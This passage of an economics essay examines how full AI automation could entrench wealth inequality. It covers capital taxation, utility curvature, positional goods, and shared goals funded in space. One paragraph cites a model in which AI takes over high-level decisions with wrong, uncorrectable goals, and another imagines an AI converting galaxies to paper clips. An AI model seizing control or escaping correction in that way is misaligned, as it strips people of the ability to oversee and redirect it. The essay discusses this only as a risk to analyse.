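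Countries would also keep their ranks. The poorest have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but once that catch-up ended, each country's relative income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help a few countries, but they earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share would probably not exceed that for a long time. Foreigners also own much of what these countries have, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

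Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, restated Laine's argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025). If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return on their wealth, so nobody overtakes anybody else. This version is milder than Trammell and Patel's because the ratios between fortunes stay the same.

Alexander doubted it would happen. He thought it fairly likely that voters would tax the largest fortunes once the economy no longer depended on private investors. Large families might also divide their wealth. If each heir has four children, a fortune is split 64 ways after three generations, though some heirs would surely keep theirs whole. He also thought differences in thrift and age could come to matter more than today's class differences. Suppose returns are a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives $50,000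 from the government. A person who invests half has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends it all has nothing.

A year later, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander told worried professionals that they would be fine even if a few oligarchs took nearly everything. According to a follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold. The post also argues that redistributing 1 per cent of wealth would preserve today's standard of living for people with no savings, and notes that the United States already redistributes about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government.

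This assumes that a small investor's wealth grows as fast as the economy. At 10 per cent a year, the economy would take 48 years to grow a hundredfold, and an investor earning 8 per cent would have about $1 million by then instead of $2.5 million. They would be much richer than before, so Alexander's point about comfort still holds, but their share would have fallen by more than half.

Laine does not predict poverty either. His best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can affect the wider world. He wants people who start with nothing to still be able to change society, and no income floor can guarantee that.

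### Objections that do not depend on poverty

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2019), in *Precis of why does inequality matter?*, describes two societies in which 99 per cent of people have the same tolerable income. In one, the remaining 1 per cent are much poorer, and in the other they are much richer. Both societies may have the same Gini coefficient, but people have different reasons to object to them. The objection to the first is what it is like to live so far below everyone else, while objections to the second depend on what the rich can do with their money. Scanlon thinks the inequality may not matter very much if the rich are athletes and entertainers without special power, but he considers it a serious problem if they own all the businesses in which others have to work, or if their money buys excessive political influence.

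The imagined country in which one household takes 90 per cent of income resembles the society with a few rich people. Under full automation the other households would not have to work for the owner, which would answer one of Scanlon's complaints but not his complaint about politics. He adds that the poor can lose out in politics even when everyone has equal influence, because a majority rich enough to do without a public service, such as state schools, may refuse to fund it for the people who still need it.

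Scanlon also thinks that everyone should have the chance to develop the abilities that positions of advantage require, however rich or poor their family is. If a person's rank depends on what their parents owned when AI arrived, developing those abilities would not change their rank.

How an inequality arose also matters to Scanlon. He denies that people have a natural right to their fortunes or deserve them independently of the rules under which they got them, so those rules need a justification that includes benefits for people who have less. Today, people often defend large fortunes as rewards for hard work and enterprise, but Trammell and Patel point out that nobody would need to encourage either once machines did all the work. Owners could still argue that they save more when they keep their returns, which makes the economy grow faster. That would meet Scanlon's test only if some of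 the growth reached people who own little.

Elizabeth Anderson, another American philosopher, defines equality by how people relate to one another instead of by how much each has. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog series summarising one of her essays, lists the three hierarchies she opposes. In a hierarchy of command, some people give orders that others must obey. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give more weight to some people's interests. In a hierarchy of esteem, some people receive honour and others contempt. A household could live on $500,000 a year and still be at the bottom of all three if it had that income only for as long as the owner allowed it.

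Critics of equality answer with the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then destroying the owner's fortune would improve the country in one respect, even though nobody would be better off, and many people find that absurd. The objection is strong against anyone who values equal amounts for their own sake, but it has less force against Scanlon and Anderson, because on their view shrinking the fortune can benefit other people, for instance by ending the owner's hold over elections.

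According to a review of his book *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, Scanlon thinks the reasons behind a policy matter more than its outcome. A lottery for a scarce good can show equal concern for everyone, though only some people win. In competitive settings such as the justice system, levelling down may even be right, because a better lawyer for one side puts the other at a disadvantage.

O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we must say in what ways inequality is bad before we can say whom principles of equality should cover. This would matter in practice if people settled space, because Alexander suggests that rich and poor might live on separate worlds and rarely or never meet. If inequality is bad because it leads to contempt and domination, this separation would remove much of the objection to it, provided the rich had no power over the other worlds.

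### Whether labour's share would reach zero

The economists do not disagree about the recent rise in the owners' share. In *The New Inequality*, Krugman (2026) describes wages as a declining share of American national income and calls concentrated ownership of capital the new source of inequality. Albrecht also finds it plausible that AI would raise the owners' share, but he disputes that it would reach 100 per cent.

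Albrecht sees two ways that capital could come to take nearly all income. Machines might become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which a person had even a relative advantage. Or capital might keep growing so much faster than the workforce that its income dwarfed wages. This second route requires that one more machine always be worth buying. Albrecht estimates that savers want a return of 3 to 5 per cent a year to put off spending, and that AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. A $100 machine would therefore have to earn at least $33 a year, however many machines already existed. If earnings ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with owners taking 70 or 80 per cent of income. Faster progress in AI makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes old machines lose value sooner.

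Trammell and Patel expect returns to exceed this threshold, since they think interest rates under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. Nobody can measure that return today, but *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share* (2021) shows that labour's share can vanish even if some jobs always remain for people. The main condition is that technology lets robots, in effect, produce more robots. Workers can keep moving into jobs that machines haven't reached. But if people keep spending roughly the same share of their budget on each product as they get richer, demand for human work can't keep up with the growth of everything else.

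Automation might also help to fund further automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) builds on a 1955 model by the economist Nicholas Kaldor, in which people save different fractions of wages and profits. If they save 10 per cent of wages and 50 per cent of profits, a rise in the capital share from 40 to 80 per cent raises total saving from 26 to 42 per cent of national income. The extra saving can buy more machines.

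Inequality could become extreme even if Albrecht is right and owners take 70 per cent of income. That is a much larger share than they take today, and people own capital far less equally than labour. But people without capital would still earn wages, so they would have a way to save and move up.

### Taxing capital or taxing consumption

Trammell and Patel want a tax on capital that takes a higher percentage from larger fortunes. They expect it to slow growth but see essentially no other way to limit inequality in wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially, and subsidize small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

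Such a tax would need cooperation between countries, because investors can move. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country would take about a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100 per cent, it would take less than a year. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Countries could instead tax land and other natural resources, which can't move, but these taxes can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of income. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth and making it easier for small investors to pool their savings.

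Albrecht objects that a capital tax would lower workers' wages. Suppose savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and the government takes half of all returns. Investments must then earn 10 per cent before tax, so projects that would earn 7 per cent don't happen, and workers have less equipment and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop investors from avoiding it by moving their money abroad, but they could still save less and consume more. In his view, the inequality Trammell and Patel describe is so extreme because capital can grow and move easily, which would also make their proposed tax fail.

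His argument is strongest while most people still live on wages. Once wages are a small part of income, people without capital depend on how much of the tax they receive as payments. Mowshowitz expects even a very small tax to be enough if a government can enforce it.

The economist Tom Holden raised a different objection, reported by Mowshowitz. Holden thinks inequality in consumption matters rather than inequality in wealth, so governments should tax spending and leave investment alone. Suppose one person spends $910 and nine others spend $10 each. A tax that takes half of everyone's spending and returns the money in equal payments would leave the rich person with $505 and each of the others with $55. The rich person would then have about 9 times as much to spend as each of the others, down from 91 times, and nobody would have to give up any capital.

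Econlib (2014) made a version of this argument in the debate over Piketty's book, warning that a wealth tax might lead the rich to consume more, while a progressive consumption tax would make wealth more unequal. Trammell and Patel concede that a consumption tax could equalise income after tax, and that a flat one with equal payments would not discourage saving in a simple model where output depends only on capital. But the tax would still leave the rich person in the example in charge of the same factories. Holden's proposal is therefore a good answer to worries about living standards but not to worries about who controls allocation.

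Governments could also prevent a permanent ranking by changing how they hand out new resources. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) criticises a published scenario in which people receive tradable claims to resources in space and the wealthy buy many of the claims. It proposes banning such sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs. After the Soviet collapse, Russian citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The essay also suggests leaving most resources unassigned at first and distributing them in later rounds.

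### How persistent the differences have to be

The prediction that the gap will keep widening depends heavily on nobody taxing the differences in saving and returns. In the two-family example, a yearly tax of 1.8 per cent on the faster-growing fortune would hold the ratio between the fortunes constant. If returns were 100 per cent and the other family still reinvested four fifths of them, the tax would have to be 10 per cent. These rates are modest compared with the returns, so whether governments would impose them depends mainly on who still has political power and how far countries cooperate.

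Without such taxes, much depends on how well ordinary people can invest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes a model by Bond and Kremens (2023) in which automation approaches completion and people face different financial frictions. These frictions, such as high fees or a lack of access to private companies, make saving harder or less rewarding, and in the model they help determine who ends up with what. A household that faces more of them falls behind even if it is as thrifty as a rich one. If AI removed these frictions and everyone saved the same fraction, the ratios between people's fortunes would stay the same, as in Alexander's version of the argument.

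In 1962 the economist Luigi Pasinetti extended Kaldor's model by letting workers save and become owners of capital. They can do this only while they earn wages. A household that bought shares before wages ended would have capital that could compound, but the quarter of Americans who now have no wealth, or owe more than they own, would have to acquire some first.

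## What a larger share is worth when the total is vast

If wealth keeps getting more unequal, many people will own a smaller share of a much larger total. How much they lose from having a smaller share depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). The case for ignoring shares is much stronger if γ is above 1 than if it is below 1.

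### One per cent or two

In the formula economists use most often, a person who consumes an amount c gets from it a value, or utility, of

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ).

When γ is exactly 1, the natural logarithm, ln c, replaces the formula. The higher γ is, the faster returns diminish. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of the next dollar to them falls to half of what it was when γ = 1, and to a quarter when γ = 2. When γ = 0, every dollar is worth the same, so the person has linear values.

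Suppose the total is W and a person could receive either a share s or a larger share s′. They would consume either sW or s′W, and the larger share is worth more to them by

u(s′W) − u(sW) = W^(1 − γ) × [s′^(1 − γ) − s^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

The total appears only in the first factor, W^(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, that factor shrinks as the total grows, so the choice between the two shares matters less. If γ is below 1, the factor grows and the choice matters more. If γ is 1, the difference is ln(s′W) − ln(sW) = ln(s′/s), and the total cancels out.

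For example, if the total is 100 units, a 1 per cent share is one unit and a 2 per cent share is two. If the total then grows a hundredfold, the same shares are 100 and 200 units.

| γ | Gain from holding 2% instead of 1% | The same gain after hundredfold growth | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 times smaller |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 10 times larger |
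| 0 (linear) | 1 | 100 | 100 times larger |

The unit of utility is arbitrary, so these numbers can only be compared within a row. One way to interpret them is to compare the gain with something that feels the same at any income, such as an hour of pain. Suppose someone would accept 100 hours of pain for the larger share before the growth. After the growth, they would accept one hour if γ = 2, 100 hours if γ = 1, and 1,000 hours if γ = 0.5.

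Abundance makes shares matter less only if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than it does under logarithmic utility. Suppose the total and a person's wealth both grow a hundredfold. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is then worth a hundredth as much to that person, but an extra 1 per cent of the total contains a hundred times as many dollars, so the two effects cancel exactly.

### What the estimates cover

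Researchers infer γ from behaviour, such as how households move spending between years or how much they give up to avoid risk. In the standard formula, γ determines both how fast returns diminish and how much a person dislikes gambling with a given fraction of their wealth. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that publication bias makes published figures too high. After correcting for it, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. At the economics figure of 1, growth makes no difference to the importance of shares.

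Some analysts already use such numbers to count a policy's benefits more heavily when they go to poorer people. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends multiplying a dollar by 5 if it goes to a household with about $14,000 a year and by 0.2 if the household has about $140,000. A dollar then counts 25 times as much for a household with a tenth of the income, which implies γ is about 1.4. At that value, hundredfold growth would make the choice between a 1 and a 2 per cent share about six times less important, compared with a hundred times less at γ = 2.

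The weights stop changing beyond those two incomes because effects on the poorest households could otherwise outweigh effects on everyone else. Equitable Growth calls the cut-offs arbitrary and says researchers know little about the value of a dollar outside them. About 85 per cent of American households fall within the range, but ordinary households in the imagined country, on $500,000 a year, are far above it, and nobody has measured γ for people far richer than anyone alive today. Even within the range, Hammitt (2026) argues, every method of estimating the value of extra income needs strong assumptions, so analysts have to choose their weights by judgement.

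### Shares against survival

A share can also become less important compared with staying alive. Advanced AI might kill everyone, which would make every share worthless. If p is the chance of a good outcome and death counts as zero, the expected value of a share s of total wealth W is p · u(sW), where u is utility.

Suppose someone has a probability p of a good outcome, in which they receive a share s of total wealth W. If their values are linear, their expected utility is p × s × W, so halving the share is exactly as bad as halving the chance of a good outcome, however large W is. If their utility is logarithmic, their expected utility is p × (ū + ln s + ln W), where ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. As W grows, being alive becomes more valuable, but doubling the share still adds the same ln 2 to the utility of a good outcome, so a larger share matters less relative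 to survival.

Putting numbers on this requires knowing how much people value their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose a 1 per cent share now gives its holder that average, $40,000 a year, and someone offers them a second 1 per cent in return for some risk of death. Jones's figure fixes the constant ū for each value of γ, and the largest risk the holder should accept is then as follows.

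| Values | Total as it is now | Total 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 7.7% | 0.07% |
| γ = 1 | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| γ = 0.5 | 12.1% | 25.7% |
| Linear | 50% | 50% |

The linear row leaves out the constant, which suits a person who cares only about what their resources achieve and puts no separate value on their own survival.

By the same calculation, a person with logarithmic utility should give up 26 per cent of their share now to remove a 5 per cent risk of death, and 41 per cent in an economy a hundred times larger. A person with linear values should give up 5 per cent in both cases. So most people have more reason to give up some of their share for safety as the economy grows, unless their γ is below 1.

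Jones applied this reasoning to humanity as a whole. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, stopping at once is best in every case he calculates.

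The result at γ = 2 is cautious because utility then has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, an average American life today scores 6 and a life with infinite consumption scores 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of death of at most one in seven. If AI also cured diseases, people could reasonably accept much larger risks, because the value of extra years of life isn't subject to the same limit.

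The risk people should accept also depends on how much they already have. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the growth is worth the risk only for people who value a year of life at less than five times their consumption. An average American values it at six times and should refuse, while someone living on $10,000 a year values it at about 4.6 times and should accept. If the people who decide how fast to build AI are much richer or poorer than everyone else, they may choose a level of risk that most people would reject.

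The size of the total and the chance of a good outcome may also be linked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that growth could explode only if AI took over high-level decisions, because human decision-making would otherwise be too slow. In its model, disaster follows if AI of that kind arrives, takes control, and either has the wrong goals or can't correct them later. If each of these four conditions has an even chance of being met, the probability of disaster is 19 per cent and the probability of extreme abundance is 6 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone could fight for a larger share of an outcome a third as likely as disaster. Even in that outcome, the AI would decide how to use resources, whatever shares people held on paper.

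### Aims that are never satisfied

The results for linear values matter if those values guide much of people's spending. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, gives a reason to expect them to guide most spending in a very rich world. Most people soon have enough of what they want for themselves, such as food and comfort, but many also have aims that more money keeps advancing. As they get richer, they spend a growing fraction on whichever aim has returns that diminish most slowly, so even a weak linear aim eventually takes nearly all their spending. Households that seem to have a γ of 1 or 2 today could therefore behave quite differently with a million times as much money.

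Some altruists have linear aims, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. Forethought points out that selfish aims can be linear too. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies as others collect coins. Institutions may fit the description even better than people, because a foundation or a church has no appetite to satisfy, and its founders can bind it to a single aim for as long as it exists.

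Rich people's behaviour today gives little reason to expect their linear aims to be generous. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, yet they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This is only weak evidence, because many may plan to give later and nobody today has to decide how to use resources on the scale of a galaxy. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population, but they could still be a small minority of that group.

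People with linear values might also end up with more than they started with, and over time they could come to own the largest holdings. They lose less by waiting, so they save more, and they will accept long odds if the prize is large enough. Someone who wants a good life near home should also be happy to sell them a claim on a distant galaxy.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a typical person would much rather have certain control over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. As long as nobody knows who will win from AI, people with this preference have good reason to agree to share both wealth and power, much as they would buy insurance. *How to Make the Future Better* similarly argues that countries should much prefer 80 per cent of a very large total to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. But a leader with linear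 values would be indifferent, since both options are worth 80 per cent of the total on average.

### Paying for what everyone wants

People can use their shares for their own ends, but they also care about things that no individual would pay for alone. Whether anyone provides these things can depend on how control over resources is divided. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Examples include an end to factory farming and less poverty in distant countries.

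Its main example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone has the same three wants. They want basic goods (x), which satisfy them quickly. They want a private project (y) that nobody else cares about, such as running simulated copies of themselves. And they care very slightly about a shared goal (g), perhaps new civilisations full of happy people. A person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g.

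If one person owns everything, they spend $400 on basic goods, the point at which another dollar would do more for the private project. They spend the rest on the project, because a dollar there is worth 5 billion times as much to them as a dollar spent on the shared goal.

If everyone has $10,000 and acts alone, each person makes the same calculation and spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on their own project, so the shared goal still gets no money even though ownership is now perfectly equal.

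Now suppose everyone agrees to contribute only if all the others do. Each dollar a person gives up then raises $10 billion for the shared goal. That $10 billion is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar spent on their project. So each person cuts their basic spending to $100 and contributes the other $9,900.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared goal |
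|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's values and the total are the same across the rows. By the formula, acting together raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. But with fewer than 5 billion owners, even a perfect agreement would put nothing toward the shared goal, because each contribution would bring in too little from others.

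An agreement like this is hard to keep. A person who kept their $10,000 while everyone else paid would have a utility of 755, so everyone is tempted to cheat. Forethought therefore favours wide ownership combined with governments that can tax people to fund goals they vote for. It doubts that private contracts would work, even with very capable AI to negotiate them. It modelled a contract that takes effect if 90 per cent of people sign. In a population of 100 million who value the shared goal at a thousandth of one per cent of their own projects, each signer would gain about $900 of benefit for every dollar paid. The contract would still succeed only about once in 100,000 attempts, because each person hopes enough others will sign without them. People might even alter their own values to stop wanting the shared goal, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

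These results depend on the shape of people's values, and Forethought says it is very unsure what that shape is. If the returns to private spending diminish, a single owner may fund more of the shared goal than many owners acting alone, because one person runs out of private wants sooner than 10 billion people do. For some common formulas, such as those with square roots, people who act together still fund the most.

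Some shared goals receive more when one person owns everything. Suppose there are 100 units to spend and ten people, each of whom wants one unit for themselves and values a unit of the shared goal at a twentieth as much. A single owner would keep one unit and put 99 into the shared goal. Ten equal owners would each keep one unit, even if they could make binding agreements, and contribute 90 in total.

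It is also possible that neither ownership nor agreement would change anything. Many people seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to causes they care about, and rarely give more when they learn that their money would achieve a lot. If they kept this habit, an agreement that multiplied the effect of each dollar wouldn't make them give more.

Wide ownership lets large groups fund what they agree on, but they may agree on something bad. They might choose to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to cooperate within a smaller group instead of with everyone. For example, a nationalist who values the nation's benefit 100 times as much as humanity's would rather join a billion compatriots in funding the nation's benefit than join 10 billion people in funding humanity's.

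Forethought describes one way even a dictator might fund shared goals. If the dictator believes that the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason much as the dictator does, funding a shared goal would be evidence that they are funding it too. The dictator would value their contributions to that goal but not their private projects. Philosophers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. If it worked, the distribution of power on Earth would matter much less, but it requires a disputed theory of rational choice and a ruler who acts on it.

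### A small rich corner of the universe

Private projects and shared goals could both become enormous if people settle space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates of between 10^18 and 10^20 reachable stars, assuming that no other civilisation has claimed them. If 10^18 stars were divided equally among 10 billion people, each person would get 100 million, and someone with a millionth of an equal share would still have a hundred.

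This seems to support people like Mowshowitz, who would gladly let others own the galaxies if his own life were long and comfortable. A common reply is that he overlooks what the galaxies could have been used for, an argument known as astronomical waste. If a badly designed AI left the solar system alone and turned everything else into paper clips, everyone alive might be rich and safe, yet most people would think something had gone terribly wrong. If twenty human owners took 99 per cent of the universe and did nothing worthwhile with it, the loss would be just as large.

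By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, the reachable stars could support about 10^35 human lives, or vastly more digital minds. How bad it would be to lose those lives depends on whether it is good to create happy people who would otherwise never exist, and philosophers disagree about that. But the argument also applies to people already alive. Usable energy is finite, so if people could live for as long as their supply lasted, someone with a hundredth of the resources would live a hundredth as long. Someone who now thinks a million years would be enough might want more when those years were nearly over.

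The objection is that a few owners may have poor aims, and everyone else would have no power to change what those owners did. Neither version objects to inequality itself. If an owner filled the galaxies with flourishing civilisations, the first version would no longer apply, however unequal the ownership.

The most hopeful possibility is that people with different values could trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and care little about what happens far away, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. Forethought suggests that the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. Such deals are possible because people differ in which places they care about, how long they will wait and how much risk they will accept. Two groups can also share the same resources if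 their aims are compatible. For example, if one values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could build a society that has both.

For people who are easily satisfied, a tiny share might be nearly as good as a large one, provided they receive it and others can't take it back. Forethought recommends reserving a small fraction of all resources for values that are easily satisfied, and Bostrom and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

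Trade does much less for two groups that both have linear values. If each owns one galaxy and wants to fill as much space as possible with its own idea of the good, a perfect compromise could at most double what either achieves alone. Often no compromise is possible. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods can hardly use the same space for both, so each achieves roughly what it could with its own share.

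Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Forethought considers such threats a serious danger even if they are rare, because on many moral views a small amount of deliberate cruelty outweighs a large amount of good. It also warns that a majority could ban what a minority values, even though the majority would give up almost nothing by allowing it.

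The date of the bargain could matter as much as the number of stars each side holds. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying claims on space, for example by making ownership of anything beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, so that a temporary lead in AI doesn't become permanent control of resources. But waiting could also make people much harder to satisfy. Forethought observes that many people would settle today for a comfortable life because they don't yet have one. Once they are rich, they may want galaxies as well.

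## Goods that growth cannot multiply

The calculations with γ assume that someone whose wealth grows a hundredfold can consume a hundred times as much. That is roughly true of clothes or computing power, but a world a hundred times richer would have the same coastline as today, and each election would still have one winner. How much of these goods a person gets depends on how much they can spend compared with other people, so even someone whose other wants are nearly satisfied can have reason to care about their share of wealth.

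### Relative needs and positional goods

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that the struggle for subsistence might by then be nearly over. But he distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them makes them feel superior to others. He thought growth might never satisfy relative needs, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Keynes still expected most people to turn to non-economic purposes and work perhaps fifteen hours a week. He expected some to keep pursuing wealth, but thought others would no longer be obliged to applaud them.

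The British economist Fred Hirsch was less hopeful in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good". In the book's opening part, *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership. As people get richer, they devote more of their spending to these desires, so each addition to output does less to give them what they want.

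Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the definition as a scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. This covers more than Keynes's relative needs, since a person can want a quiet beach without wanting to feel superior to anyone. The reason growth can't supply more of a positional good varies from one good to another.

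- **Goods fixed in supply** include a particular beach and an original painting. Crowding can also fix the supply. An undiscovered holiday village stops being one when enough people find it, even if the place itself is as beautiful as before.
- **Goods defined by rank** include first place and high status. A rich society can make any number of medals, but only one runner can win the race. Goods that factories can make without limit also serve this purpose. Donald Hirsch, in *Note Biografiche*, looking back on his father's book after 25 years, reports that the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on toys between 1968 and 1995. By then they were spending about seven times as much as the poorest fifth.
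- **Goods contested through spending** include legal victories and political attention. A simple formula that economists use for such contests makes each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. If two companies in a lawsuit each spend $1 million, each has a 50 per cent chance. If each spends $10 million, the chance is still 50 per cent and the lawyers are $18 million richer. If one spends $100 million and the other $10 million, the first wins 91 per cent of the time.

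Tyssedal describes three things that can happen when too many people want a positional good. Without restrictions, it gets crowded. If people can own it, it goes to the highest bidders. If employers or schools select people for it, being selected gets harder. For example, when more applicants for a fixed number of senior jobs have degrees, they need more education to get the same jobs. Hirsch considered most of this competition wasteful, because people work harder while the supply of these goods stays the same.

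### Nine plots by the sea

Suppose a town of 100 households rents out nine beach plots to the highest bidders each year. Each household has an income of $100,000 and will spend up to a tenth of it on beach land, so the rent settles at $10,000 and nine households get a plot.

If every income rises tenfold, each household can bid $100,000 for a beach plot. Everyone can buy much more of other goods, but the rent on the plots also rises tenfold, and nine households still get one.

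Now suppose that 99 incomes rise tenfold, to $1 million, and one rises a hundredfold, to $10 million. A tenth of the richest household's income is $1 million, enough to bid $111,000 for each of the nine plots. The other households can bid at most $100,000, so the richest can outbid them by paying slightly more than that for each plot. It has 9 per cent of the town's income but gets all the beach land, and the others get none although each is ten times richer than before.

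The outcome depends on what the rich household wants and on who owned the land to begin with. If the household wants only one plot, the other eight go to its neighbours. If it buys all nine as an investment, it will rent most of them out, and the neighbours will still have the beach but pay rent to a new landlord. If nine families had owned their plots outright, they could have refused to sell.

### When automation raises rents

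Korinek argues that only relative prices matter for who gets what, in reply to some people in Silicon Valley who expect advanced AI to make all prices fall dramatically. If a robot once cost as much as a small house and now costs a hundredth as much, the house costs a hundred robots. Prices can't all fall relative to one another, so he thinks computers, robots and human labour may get cheaper while housing, energy and food get more expensive.

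Korinek predicts which prices will rise by asking what the economy can reproduce. A leading AI chip cost about $60,000 when he wrote in 2024, but he was certain that the same computing power would soon be much cheaper. Land can't be reproduced, though high prices encourage people to use less of it, for example by building skyscrapers. Energy and raw materials are in between, because better technology makes more of them accessible. He also notes that laws create some scarcity. A patented medicine may cost almost nothing to make and still be too expensive for many patients, and a government could end that kind of scarcity by changing the law.

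A good can get dearer relative to robots without its owners taking more of what people spend. Song examines when they do. In his model people buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Some of the economy's resources go into making the automated good. The total rent that owners of the fixed good receive is

rent = k × (R − E),

where R is the economy's total resources, E is what people spend on the automated good, and k is how strongly they want the fixed good compared with everything else. With R = 100 and k = 1, the results are as follows.

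| What happens to the automated good | Spending on it | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before further automation | 60 | 40 |
| It gets cheaper and people soon have enough | 20 | 80 |
| It gets cheaper and people buy far more | 80 | 20 |

A falling price therefore raises rents only if people spend less in total on the automated good, which leaves them more money to compete for land. If AI made films almost free and people watched only a few more, they could use the savings to bid more for houses. They would have no savings to bid with if they spent the money on personal films that take huge amounts of computing to make.

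In the simplest version of the model, where everyone is alike, the change in rents depends on how quickly returns to the automated good diminish. Song measures this with a number of the same kind as γ. Rents rise if it is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and fall if it is below 1. This weakens the case for ignoring shares, which relies on γ being above 1. People who are soon satisfied with what machines can make gain little from a larger share of it, but they then spend more of their money competing for goods that machines can't make.

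The rent does have a ceiling in the model. In the example it can't exceed 100, however cheap the automated good becomes.

Song also calculates how the fixed good is divided. When k = 1, each person's portion is the average of their share of the fixed asset and their share of the other purchasing power left after everyone has bought automated goods. Someone with 1 per cent of that purchasing power and no land gets the use of 0.5 per cent of the land, while someone with the same purchasing power and 9 per cent of the land gets the use of 5 per cent.

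Dividing one asset equally can therefore make access less equal. Suppose Ada has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and owns 20 per cent of the land, while Ben has the reverse. Each gets half the use of the land. If a reform divides ownership of the land equally, Ada gets 65 per cent of the use and Ben 35 per cent, because the reform took away some of the land that made up for his lower income. In most countries, though, people with high incomes also own more land, so equalising ownership would make access more equal.

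A good in fixed supply doesn't always earn a high rent. In one of Song's cases, the stock of computer chips is fixed, but better technology lets the same chips do more and demand doesn't grow, so their rent falls almost to nothing. In another, the chips cap how much the economy can produce, and their owners keep collecting a large rent. The model has only one fixed good and leaves out monopoly, new construction and the pleasure people take in having more than others.

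### How much people care about rank

People compete for positional goods partly because they want the goods and partly because they care about their rank. Surveys have tried to isolate the concern for rank. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between a world where they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so the second world offered twice the purchasing power. About half chose the first. Respondents cared most about rank in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holidays.

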